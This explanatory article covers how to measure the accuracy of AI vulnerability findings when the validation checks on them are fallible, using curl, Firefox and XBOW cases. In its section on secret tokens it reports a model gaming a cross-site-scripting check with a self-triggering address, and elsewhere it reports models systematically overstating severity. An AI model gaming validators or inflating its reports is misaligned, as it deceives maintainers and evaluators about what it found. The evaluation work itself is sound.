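# Estimating the accuracy of AI vulnerability findings when the validation harness is fallible

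## Findings, validation harnesses and their error rates

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of language models to search software for security weaknesses. A model reads a program's source code, or probes a running copy, and reports that the program contains a particular vulnerability. Each such report is a finding, and the model or AI system that produces it is the finder. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had counted 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

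Developers often use an automated check, called a validation harness, to confirm or reject each of a model's vulnerability findings before people review them. The harness sometimes confirms false findings and rejects real ones, and these errors carry over into any estimate of the model's accuracy based on the harness's verdicts.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger (glossary entry *vulnerability*). An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for instance to steal data. A proof of concept (PoC) only shows that some input triggers the vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A CVE record is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue. Its identifier lets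 different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024).

### One finding, from hypothesis to verdict

*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding memory errors in C and C++ programs. One of its findings concerned OpenEXR, a widely used library for reading and writing high-dynamic-range images.

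Revelio first has an inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, go through the source code file by file and list suspected errors. In OpenEXR, the model flagged a function that unpacks a compressed table of strings. Each entry starts with a length field of one or two bytes, depending on the previous entry's size. The function read that field without checking that the entry was long enough to contain it, so a crafted file could make the program read past the end of the entry. At this stage the finding was a guess based on the source code. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a system for building web exploits, argues that language models' findings should count only as potential vulnerabilities until confirmed.

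A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote the PoC, a script that generates a malicious input. The input had to pass the parser's other checks and contain an entry longer than 255 bytes followed by one shorter than two bytes. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs, had run on OpenEXR for six years without exposing the bug.

The harness ran OpenEXR on the PoC under a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors as a program runs. The sanitizer reported an out-of-bounds read. Revelio also repeats the run in a fresh process before it accepts a result, so that a stale crash or a model's misreading of a log cannot count as a success. The verdict was "confirmed". Hou and colleagues then checked the finding by hand and reported it. The maintainers patched every affected release, and the bug, which had been in the code for ten years, received the identifier CVE-2026-42216.

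Many findings end without a clear result. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) ran automatically generated exploit tests on 190 findings, most of them in web software. The tests confirmed 144 and failed to reproduce 13. The other 33 were inconclusive, blocked or ended in an error, and are best treated as unresolved. The tests therefore confirmed 76% of all findings, or 92% if the unresolved ones are excluded. Korda and Evron note that a failed exploit does not prove the code safe, since some real vulnerabilities need a complicated environment or exact timing that a test container cannot supply.

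Harnesses that rely on a model's judgement can reject real bugs too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives the case of an Android kernel driver in which a negative number supplied by the user could turn into a large positive bound and cause an overflow. Filtering by a language model had missed the bug, and so had manual review, although the vendor had a patch for it. (That paper uses "harness" in an older sense, for a program that sets up the state in which an analyst examines a piece of code. Other writers use the word for the software that runs a language model. A validation harness is neither of these. It is the whole procedure that turns a finding into a verdict.)

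### Filter and yardstick

A harness can filter out findings before people spend time on them, and it can also supply the verdicts that evaluators use to score the finder.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) scores each run using only its validation harness, with no person judging the individual findings. After the model's session ends, a verifier replays every saved PoC under sanitizers. The score is the number of distinct crashes, where two crashes count as the same if they share the sanitizer, the crash type and the top three entries of the call stack.

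Hou and colleagues compared Revelio with general coding agents on 100 codebases, each with one known vulnerability. A sanitizer check upheld 55 of the 107 vulnerabilities Claude Code claimed, a false-positive rate of 49%, and all 175 that Revelio claimed, a rate of 0%. But Revelio reports a finding only after a sanitizer has confirmed it, so scoring its findings by rerunning them under a sanitizer nearly guarantees a rate of 0%. Claude Code's 49% includes claims whose PoC failed to reproduce, and some of those may have been real vulnerabilities with a broken PoC. A separate trial on seven mature projects provides better evidence for Revelio's confirmations, because the researchers checked all 19 reported vulnerabilities by hand and maintainers fixed 10 within about two weeks.

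An error that is tolerable when a harness filters findings may not be tolerable when it is used to measure the finder's accuracy. Maintainers short of time might accept a harness that rejects a fifth of the real vulnerabilities if it also removes most of the false ones. But if evaluators use the same harness to score the finder, the finder gets no credit for the real vulnerabilities that the harness rejects.

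### Measures for the finder and for the harness

A finder's precision is the share of its findings that are real vulnerabilities, and its recall is the share of the code's real vulnerabilities that it reports. Powers (2020) notes in *Evaluation* that neither measure takes account of true negatives. This suits a finder, which usually doesn't record what it considered harmless.

The harness gives verdicts of both kinds, so it needs a measure for each:

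- Sensitivity is the probability that the harness confirms a finding that is real.
- Specificity is the probability that it rejects a finding that is false.

Changing a harness to accept fewer false findings often makes it reject more real ones. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* gives an example from XBOW, which builds AI agents for security testing. Suppose a model reports that an attacker can read any file on a server. The harness can require either one web request that returns the server's password file or a script that fetches any file by name. Requiring the script lets through fewer false findings but rejects more real ones.

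Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. As *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains, a J of 1 means that the test is always right, and a J of 0 means that its result carries no information. A harness that confirmed 60% of real findings and 60% of false ones would have a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.40 and a J of 0. A negative J means that the harness confirms false findings at a higher rate than real ones.

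These measures are standard in diagnostic medicine, which has long had to judge tests against imperfect evidence. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines the main terms. The index test is the test being evaluated. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and only an error-free reference standard is a gold standard. In an example from *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (Broemeling, 2011), the index test is an exercise stress test for coronary artery disease and the reference standard is an angiogram, an image of the heart's arteries.

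| Diagnostic medicine | Vulnerability discovery |
|---|---|
| Target condition | A real vulnerability |
| Index test | The finder |
| Reference standard | The validation harness |
| Sensitivity of the index test | Recall of the finder |
| Positive predictive value of the index test | Precision of the finder |

Medical studies usually report an index test's sensitivity and specificity. A fallible reference standard also has its own sensitivity and specificity, and Broemeling warns that estimates of the index test's accuracy made against it can mislead. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had. Similarly, a harness's error rates can't be measured once and reused everywhere, because a harness that does well on image parsers may do badly on network servers.

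Security writers also use some of these names differently. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "true positive rate" as the share of firm-reviewed findings confirmed as real, which was 94.2% in November 2026. This is an apparent precision, the share of findings that a check confirms, whereas Powers uses the term for recall. Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic says that a firm may have marked a finding true or false in error. In Revelio, the "false-positive rate" is the share of claims that failed the check, whereas in medicine the term means one minus specificity. Writers also disagree about what should count as "real". Hou and colleagues, for example, reported 16 reproducible crashes as ordinary bugs because such crashes seldom have a serious security impact.

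### Why rare conditions give many false alarms

A test with low error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test detects 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

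Bayes' rule gives the general result. For a harness, let p be the share of findings that are real before the check, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then:

P(real, given confirmed) = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

The numerator is the share of all findings that are real and confirmed. The denominator adds the share that are false but that the harness wrongly confirms. When p is tiny, confirmed false findings outnumber confirmed real ones unless specificity is very close to 1.

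Axelsson applied the rule to alarms for computer break-ins, assuming an installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

Dolan-Gavitt makes the same argument about vulnerabilities, which are rare among the places where a model might suspect one. Korda and Evron analysed eight projects containing 64,132 functions and sent 190 candidates for exploit testing. A finder that wrongly flagged 1% of those functions would produce about 640 false findings, over three times as many. Dolan-Gavitt reported that simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real gave very high false-positive rates. XBOW therefore asks the model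 for evidence and checks it with ordinary code, for example by planting a secret string on a server and seeing whether the model can return it.

The harness filters a list that the finder has already narrowed down, so p is the finder's precision, which is usually far higher than the share of all functions that are vulnerable.

### A running example with the truth visible

Suppose a body of code holds 1,400 real vulnerabilities. A model makes 1,000 findings, of which 700 are real and 300 false, and no two real findings describe the same vulnerability. The harness has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and it reaches a verdict on every finding.

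| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness confirms | 560 | 30 | 590 |
| Harness rejects | 140 | 270 | 410 |
| All findings | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow from these counts and from the 1,400 vulnerabilities in the code.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the finder | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Apparent precision | 590 / 1,000 | 59% |
| Precision of the confirmed list | 560 / 590 | 95% |
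| Recall before the filter | 700 / 1,400 | 50% |
| Recall after the filter | 560 / 1,400 | 40% |
| Youden's J of the harness | 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 | 0.70 |

Apparent precision is 11 percentage points too low because the harness rejects 140 real findings and confirms only 30 false ones. Apparent and true precision would match only if those two numbers were equal. The 95% figure fairly describes the findings maintainers receive, but a company that quoted it as the model's precision would be crediting the model with the harness's filtering. About a third of the rejected findings are real, and losing them lowers recall from 50% to 40%.

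The 95% depends on the finder as well as the harness. If a much weaker model produced 1,000 findings, of which only 10 were real vulnerabilities, the same harness, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would confirm 8 of the real ones and 99 of the 990 false ones. About 7% of the confirmed findings would then be real.

In practice an evaluator sees only the right-hand column (590 confirmed, 410 rejected) and does not know the split between real and false or the figure of 1,400. The later sections also treat these as unknown, and try to estimate them from the verdicts and any further checks the evaluator has the resources to run.

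## What counts as a real vulnerability

The number of real findings in the running example, 700, depends on what the evaluator means by "real". Medical researchers face the same choice when they define the target condition. Before measuring how well an exercise test detects coronary artery disease, they must decide how narrow an artery has to be for the patient to count as diseased.

In November 2026, Anthropic sent 45 vulnerability reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, published the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers agreed that 41 of the reports identified a problem in the code, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Precision was therefore 91% if any defect counts, and 11% if only accepted vulnerabilities count.

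The definition also changes the measured accuracy of a harness. Suppose a harness confirms those 41 reports and rejects the other four. It identifies defects perfectly, with a Youden's J of 1. If only accepted vulnerabilities count as real, its sensitivity is still 100%, but it rejects only four of the 40 reports that the maintainers turned down, so its specificity is 10% and its J is 0.10.

### Five definitions

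Evaluators can choose among at least five definitions, listed here from weakest to strictest:

- Defect: the code does something its developers did not intend.
- Reachable: an attacker can trigger the defect, for instance by supplying a file or running a server that the program contacts.
- Boundary: triggering the defect breaks a protection that the project undertakes to provide.
- Accepted: the maintainer agrees that it is a vulnerability.
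- New: nobody had already reported or fixed it.

NIST's definition is closest to "reachable", since it asks whether a threat source could exploit or trigger the weakness.

Some projects document their security boundary. The vulnerability disclosure policy for curl excludes small memory leaks, flaws in test code and unreleased code, and most problems that arise only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way. It also excludes most crashes that a malicious server can cause, provided they lead to nothing worse. Such a server could do similar harm by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data, and curl's maintainers expect applications to cope with ordinary crashes.

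The order does not always hold. The Linux kernel project gained the right to issue its own CVE identifiers in February 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), it then began assigning them to thousands of backported bug fixes (fixes copied into older versions). A Linux CVE record may therefore show little more than that someone fixed a bug. Newness is also independent of the other conditions, since both trivial bugs and serious vulnerabilities can be new or already known.

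### Hard cases

In the table below, each definition includes the ones to its left.

| Finding | Defect | Reachable | Boundary | Accepted | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that only a developer can cause, by misusing the library | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Crash that a malicious server can cause in curl | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| Medium-severity flaw found only in four-year-old releases of curl | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
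| Vulnerability that someone else has already reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tenth crash from a root cause already reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Merged with the first | No |

Even the "yes" for the developer's crash is disputable. If the documentation forbids the call that causes the crash, the code arguably has no defect.

The curl maintainers fix all known bugs, including those they don't regard as security problems. But they close reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities that affect only releases more than three years old without action, because they lack the time. An evaluator who uses maintainers' fixes to decide which findings are real vulnerabilities will therefore count many plain bugs and miss some vulnerabilities.

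Whether a duplicate should count depends on what the estimate is for. A model that finds a known vulnerability without help shows the same skill as one that finds a new vulnerability, but the maintainer gains nothing from the report. It also depends on whether a finding must be new when the model makes it or when the maintainer receives the report. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Some of these may have been new when the model found them.

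### How curl judged two sets of findings

The first set came from Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes receiving a report in May 2026 from someone with access, who had used the model to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the model itself had confirmed by checking each candidate against the source code again.

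The curl security team spent several hours on the five findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that the documentation already mentions, and Stenberg called these false positives. The team classed the last as "just a bug". Precision was one in five for accepted vulnerabilities and two in five for defects. The report also described bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities. Stenberg put the total at about twenty, with barely any false positives. In this scan, the model was better at spotting defects than at judging which were security problems.

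The 45 reports in November came from OSS Scanner. Projects that enrol in this service receive reports from Anthropic's strongest models without prior human review, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains. The scanner had rated one finding as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
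| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The finding rated medium was one of the five accepted, but at low severity. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

An earlier count gave a higher acceptance rate than the final one. On November 9, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) listed 34 published reports, of which the maintainers had rejected 19, accepted six as low severity and left nine open. They had accepted 18% of all the reports, or 24% of those they had decided. The final count had five acceptances rather than six, and Stenberg does not explain the difference. The maintainers may have changed a verdict, which curl's procedure allows, or VulnCheck may have included a report from someone else.

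VulnCheck argued that the curl verdicts cast doubt on the 94.2% true positive rate that Anthropic publishes for its wider disclosure programme. But that rate counts real bugs as true positives even when they fall outside a project's threat model, so it is more comparable to the 91% of curl reports that identified a problem than to the 11% that curl accepted as vulnerabilities.

Stenberg says the curl project has also decided to raise its requirements for low severity gradually, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), he uses "none" both for issues with no security risk and for issues whose risk is too small to rate as low. As the requirements became stricter, a model's measured precision would fall even if its findings stayed the same.

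curl had a low acceptance rate for vulnerability reports before the current wave of AI reports. When the project was 24 years old, Stenberg wrote in *This busy-loop is not a security issue* that the team had accepted 17 of 129 reports over two years, or 13%. The November 2026 reports stood out for their share of plain bugs, which was 80%, compared with about 43% earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

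In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic had also used the scanner to find a much worse error, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have used it to run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg says the team confirmed the error within hours and rated it high severity. It reached curl separately, so it is not among the 45.

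### Firefox's request for unvalidated crashes

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how three Anthropic researchers validated the first bug that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser before filing it. By the time they had finished, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. After discussing the process with them, a researcher at Mozilla, which develops Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each case, even if some of the crashes had no security implications.

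Anthropic submitted 112 unique reports to Mozilla, and the work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. That is about one for every five reports, a ratio not far from curl's. Yet Mozilla welcomed the reports, while Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings remained so trivial. Severity probably explains part of the difference. None of the 45 curl reports was rated above low, and Stenberg complains that AI models often find strange combinations of options no real application would use. A browser, by contrast, runs untrusted code from every page its user visits.

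Under a stricter definition, in which a bug is real only if the model can exploit it, nearly all of the Firefox reports would count as false, including most of those that Mozilla rated high severity. Ben Asher and colleagues also asked the model to turn the bugs into working exploits. It succeeded in two cases over several hundred attempts, in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences.

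### Crashes, root causes and advisories

Precision also depends on what the evaluator counts as one vulnerability. One missing length check can crash a program in many places, and a tool that groups crashes by call stack may treat each as a separate vulnerability. It can also merge two different errors that crash the program in the same function.

The running example avoids this problem because no two of its real findings describe the same vulnerability. Suppose instead that the 700 real findings came from 400 root causes, while each of the 300 false findings was a separate mistake.

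| Unit | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Root cause, with 300 separate mistakes | 400 / 700 | 57% |
| Root cause, with only 100 separate mistakes | 400 / 500 | 80% |

In the last row, the model also repeats its mistakes, so the 300 false findings come from only 100 separate errors. Removing duplicates lowers precision when real findings repeat more often than false ones, and raises it when false findings repeat more. A third ratio, the yield, is 40% here (400 distinct vulnerabilities from 1,000 reports). It is useful for planning maintainers' time, but it mixes two units, vulnerabilities and reports. The Firefox figure of 22 vulnerabilities from 112 reports may also be a yield.

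Advisories do not match root causes one to one either. Anthropic lists one finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, under two CVE identifiers. The finding's title places the crash at a line in the sanitizer's own code, so a reader cannot tell from it where the mistake in FreeRDP is. Maintainers also fix some vulnerabilities without publishing an advisory, so the number of advisories can be higher or lower than the number of root causes.

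A "duplicate" can be a finding that matches another finding from the same source, or one that matches an already known issue. In its public ledger, Anthropic uses the word in the first sense and marks findings that match an already known issue as withdrawn. VulnCheck found that the ledger's duplicates had risen from two in September 2026 to more than 1,600 in November, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same bugs first. Under Anthropic's definition, the increase mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once.

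### Disagreement about severity

Many evaluators care only about serious vulnerabilities, which makes severity part of the definition. Anthropic's ledger can hold three severity ratings for each finding: one from Claude, one from the security firm that reviewed it and one from the maintainer. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. So for at least 40% of these findings, Claude gave a critical or high rating and the maintainer gave a lower one.

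Maintainers usually give their rating in a published advisory, so the comparison leaves out findings that they didn't consider worth an advisory. The gap could be wider across all findings.

Outside reviewers also gave lower severity ratings than the model. Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software, reports on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them valid, but only 62.4% both valid and high or critical. The lower figure measures how often the model is right when it reports a serious vulnerability.

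It is hard to tell where the ratings diverge. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic does not publish the inputs to CVSS, a standard system that scores severity from factors such as the difficulty of an attack. The curl project rejects CVSS and uses its own four severity levels.

### Technical definitions and maintainers' verdicts

A technical definition, such as "an attacker can make the program write outside its allotted memory", is easier to apply consistently. Two evaluators testing the same software should reach the same answer, now or in five years. Maintainers' verdicts vary between projects, as Linux and curl show, and can change when a team is short of time. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes curl's maintainers as overloaded and says he personally aims to decline more reports of flaws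 that do not hurt any users. That policy may be sensible for curl, but it makes acceptance a poor measure of whether one model is better than another. Maintainers also leave many reports unanswered, and attackers can exploit a flaw whether or not the project counts it as a vulnerability.

One argument for using the maintainer's verdict is that maintainers know things that are hard to learn from the code alone, such as which behaviour they intended, which options people use together and which problems they have already heard about. A technical check could easily have accepted the three documented shortcomings in the Mythos report as vulnerabilities. Maintainers also have to spend time on each report, and a purely technical definition would reward a model for sending them hundreds of harmless defects. They are not entirely free to reject valid findings, either. Stenberg notes that the CVE Program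 has an appeals process, so if curl declines to give a true vulnerability an identifier, someone else can assign one.

A written security boundary is a partial compromise because outsiders can apply it without waiting for the maintainer, but it still leaves room for judgement. The curl policy, for example, describes its list of exclusions as incomplete and allows for argument about what the documentation means.

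"Reachable and across the written boundary" is usually the better definition for comparing models, provided evaluators use the same version of the policy for each. The maintainer's verdict is a better predictor of how much useful work a model will bring to a project. Evaluators should publish both results where they are available, because the difference between them is informative, as with 91% and 11% at curl.

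### Writing down the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. For precision it has this form:

precision = (units that meet the target condition) / (all units in the chosen set)

The evaluator has to specify every part before looking at the verdicts. For the November reports to curl, a complete version would be:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Finder | OSS Scanner, as Anthropic ran it on curl before November 5, 2026 |
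| Set | The 45 findings reported as vulnerabilities, without the 23 ordinary bugs in the same email |
| Unit | One report |
| Target condition | A vulnerability of low severity or higher |
| Judge | The curl maintainers, under their policy at the time |
| Cut-off date | November 18, 2026 |
| Unresolved findings | None |

The answer is 5/45, or 11%. With a cut-off of November 9, the evaluator would also have needed a rule for how to count the nine reports that were still open. By VulnCheck's count, precision among the 34 published reports could have ranged from 18%, if curl rejected all nine, to 44%, if it accepted them all.

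The evaluator must also say whether the estimand covers only these findings or also the scanner's future ones. For the 45 reports, 11% is the observed proportion. As an estimate of how the scanner would do on similar code, it has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24% if the reports are independent. Reports on a single program probably aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Recall must use the same target condition and unit, because they determine how many vulnerabilities the code contains. In the running example, a stricter definition would change both the total of 1,400 and the 700 that the model found.

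The definition of a real vulnerability should not include the harness's verdict. Otherwise the harness can never be wrong, and the estimated accuracy measures only how often the harness confirms the model's findings.

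## How validation harnesses go wrong

A harness cannot observe a vulnerability directly. It records something simpler, such as a crash, and evaluators infer from the record that the finding is real. Five kinds of harness are common:

| Harness | What it records | What evaluators infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | The PoC makes the program crash or sets off a memory-error report | The software has a memory error that an attacker can trigger |
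| Vulnerable and patched builds | The PoC gives a signal on the old build but not on the repaired one | The signal comes from the flaw that the patch removed |
| Secret token | The finder returns a random string planted where attackers should have no access | An attacker could reach other protected data the same way |
| LLM reviewer | A model's opinion of the report and the code | The flaw exists and is exploitable |
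| Human triager | An expert's opinion, often after running the PoC | The flaw exists and matters to the project |

Evaluators often combine several checks. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) grades findings on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the model's unverified report. Above it, in order, are reviews by models, a working proof of concept, a comparison with patched code, and confirmation by a maintainer.

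### Crashes under a sanitizer

AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, surrounds each object in memory with regions called red zones and temporarily quarantines freed memory (*MallocSan*, 2026). It reports an error if the program touches a red zone or quarantined memory.

Real errors can escape both. *LiteRSan* (2025) notes that a large overflow can jump over a red zone, and that the evidence of a use-after-free disappears once the program reuses the memory. *Tech-ASan* (2025) reports that AddressSanitizer missed 56 violations involving a single string-copying function in a standard suite of test programs with known errors. Many vulnerabilities also involve no memory error. *Antiproof* (2026) points out that sanitizers cover only a limited set of vulnerability classes, and a missing password check, for example, doesn't cause a crash.

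False confirmations often come from the code that sets up the test. A library cannot run on its own, so testers write a small driver program, which fuzzing researchers call a "fuzz harness", to pass inputs to it. A driver that calls functions in the wrong order or gives the wrong buffer size can crash a sound library. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), drivers written by a language model produced 43 false crashes and 15 real ones. *FuzzAgent* (2026) gives false-positive rates of 94% to more than 99% for three earlier tools. Its own automated triage accepted 128 crashes as real, but 26 of them (20%) were false. In 12 of those 26 cases, the model failed to retrieve the documented limits on how programs may use the library.

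A bad driver can also hide real bugs. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, audited 586 drivers in use at OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, and found 53 quality violations. Repairing the drivers exposed two library bugs they had masked, one of which had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for over 25 years.

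Simple rules catch only some of these mistakes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for bug discovery, discards a crash if it occurs in the driver. But if the driver passes an invalid argument that makes the library crash, the crash counts as valid because it occurs in the library.

### Vulnerable and patched builds

A sanitizer can detect an error without showing that the reported flaw caused it. Running the same PoC on a build with the flaw fixed helps to establish the cause. CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, accepts a PoC only if it works on the vulnerable version and not on the fixed one.

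This comparison assumes that the patch removes the flaw and changes nothing else that matters. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a patch that left part of the flaw in place. The Java library plexus-utils unpacked archives without checking where each file would land. In 2016 its developers added a check that the file's path began with the name of the target folder. The name of a neighbouring folder, "target_EVIL", also begins with "target", so a malicious archive could still write there until the developers closed the gap more than nine years later. A correct PoC that used the neighbouring folder would have worked on both the original and the 2016 build, so the harness would have rejected it.

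A patch can also stop a PoC that never exploited the reported flaw. *PoCo* (2025), which covers exploits for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), considers a two-step attack. A PoC that completes only the first step never reaches the flaw, but if the patch blocks that step, the PoC fails on the patched build and looks correct. Security updates also often fix several vulnerabilities at once, as *Patch2Vuln* (2026) found with Ubuntu packages, so a PoC for one flaw can appear to confirm a report about another.

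*The History Is the Detector* (2026) warns that a patch may stop the PoC by breaking the build. The system it describes then removes the patch and requires the signal to return. This rules out a PoC that stopped working by chance, but not a patch that breaks the build, so evaluators also need to check that the patched program still works normally.

New findings have no official patch. An evaluator can ask a model to write one, but then the verdict depends on the quality of that patch.

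### Secret tokens

XBOW can plant secret strings in a file outside the website's folders, in the application's database or on an internal server. To test for flaws in the application's own permission rules, a person can put one in another user's private profile.

A token check is useful because it takes judgement out of the final step. Dolan-Gavitt describes a case where a quoting mistake made an agent read the password file on its own machine, and the agent took it for the server's. A reviewer could easily miss this because password files look alike. A random token exists only on the target and the model can't guess it, so ordinary code can verify the finding by comparing two strings. A token check therefore comes close to the very high specificity needed when vulnerabilities are rare.

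Checking for a token does not quite achieve the "zero false positives" of the talk's title, because a token shows that the model gained access, but not that the developers meant to forbid it. Many home storage devices, for instance, are designed to let users read any file on the server. Test setups can also produce false positives. When XBOW's testers left default passwords in place, many apparent successes came from agents logging in as the administrator.

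False rejections are a bigger limitation. Tokens work for flaws that expose secrets, but an attack that only crashes a server or alters a record reveals no token. Dolan-Gavitt says that business-logic errors are also hard to validate automatically, as are flaws that let one user open another's records.

Some checks don't need a planted token, so testers can use them on systems they don't control, but these checks are easier to fool. XBOW's harness confirmed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code, by opening an address and waiting for a dialog box. The harness did not check the type of address, and a model supplied one that opened the box by itself.

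### LLM reviewers

An LLM reviewer can assess any type of vulnerability, including those that produce no crash and reveal no token. But it usually works from the report and the source code alone, so it can share the finder's mistaken assumptions.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the library responded to altered ones. All ten reviews relied on the assumption that a message with valid padding would yield the real key. Another instance of the model then compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases, and got identical responses where the flaw would have produced different ones.

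Agarwal's reviewers also unanimously rejected a real overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. An agent given different instructions later found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2026-41254. Because reviewers can all make the same mistake, ten agreeing reviews are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

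Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how often models wrongly reject their own findings. They ran 12 models twice each on a production codebase and had them review what they found. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review, which included running PoCs, classified 680 of these as real, 541 as false and 11 as uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

Fewer real findings were lost than this suggests, because many of the rejected reports duplicated ones the same model had kept. After removing duplicates, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 3,979 real findings kept and 455 lost, summed over the 24 runs. Sensitivity was therefore about 90%, counting ordinary bugs as real, and ranged from 77% to 98% across models.

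Models can also accept far too many exploits as genuine. In *Ulysses*, 42% of the exploits claimed by the most elaborate agent were genuine, compared with 19% for a simple one. The system's own check on the exploit's effect scored 100%, but only because an exploit was counted as genuine if its effect succeeded.

Reviewers do much better when they already have the answer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to decide whether findings matched known vulnerabilities. The model agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50, and both errors were false rejections. This is weak evidence of how well the model would judge new findings, which is a harder task.

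### Human triagers

Human triagers can run the PoC and read the code, but they also rely on how a report looks. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, notes that a well-written report used to suggest careful analysis, but now anyone can generate one. It adds that developers fix many vulnerabilities without public notice. If a model presents one of these vulnerabilities as new, the triager may find no record that contradicts the claim.

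Expert review does miss errors. FuzzAgent's developers reproduced and validated 108 crashes themselves, and then excluded six of them after feedback from maintainers.

Real findings can fail validation for reasons unrelated to the code. When Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 open-source projects about AI-generated drivers and bug reports, 58% never replied and 10% refused. Maintainers worried mainly about the number of false reports from earlier automated tools. If an evaluator counted silence as rejection, the model's measured accuracy would depend on whether maintainers replied as well as on whether its findings were correct.

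### Why a failed test is weak evidence

As Korda and Evron note, a failed exploit does not prove the code safe. An exploit needs only one route to the flaw, but showing that no flaw exists would require ruling out every route. The PoC may also contain a mistake, or its input may never reach the suspected code. *Patch2Vuln* gives examples from common Linux packages, where a flaw may appear only with extremely long inputs or a particular combination of network settings.

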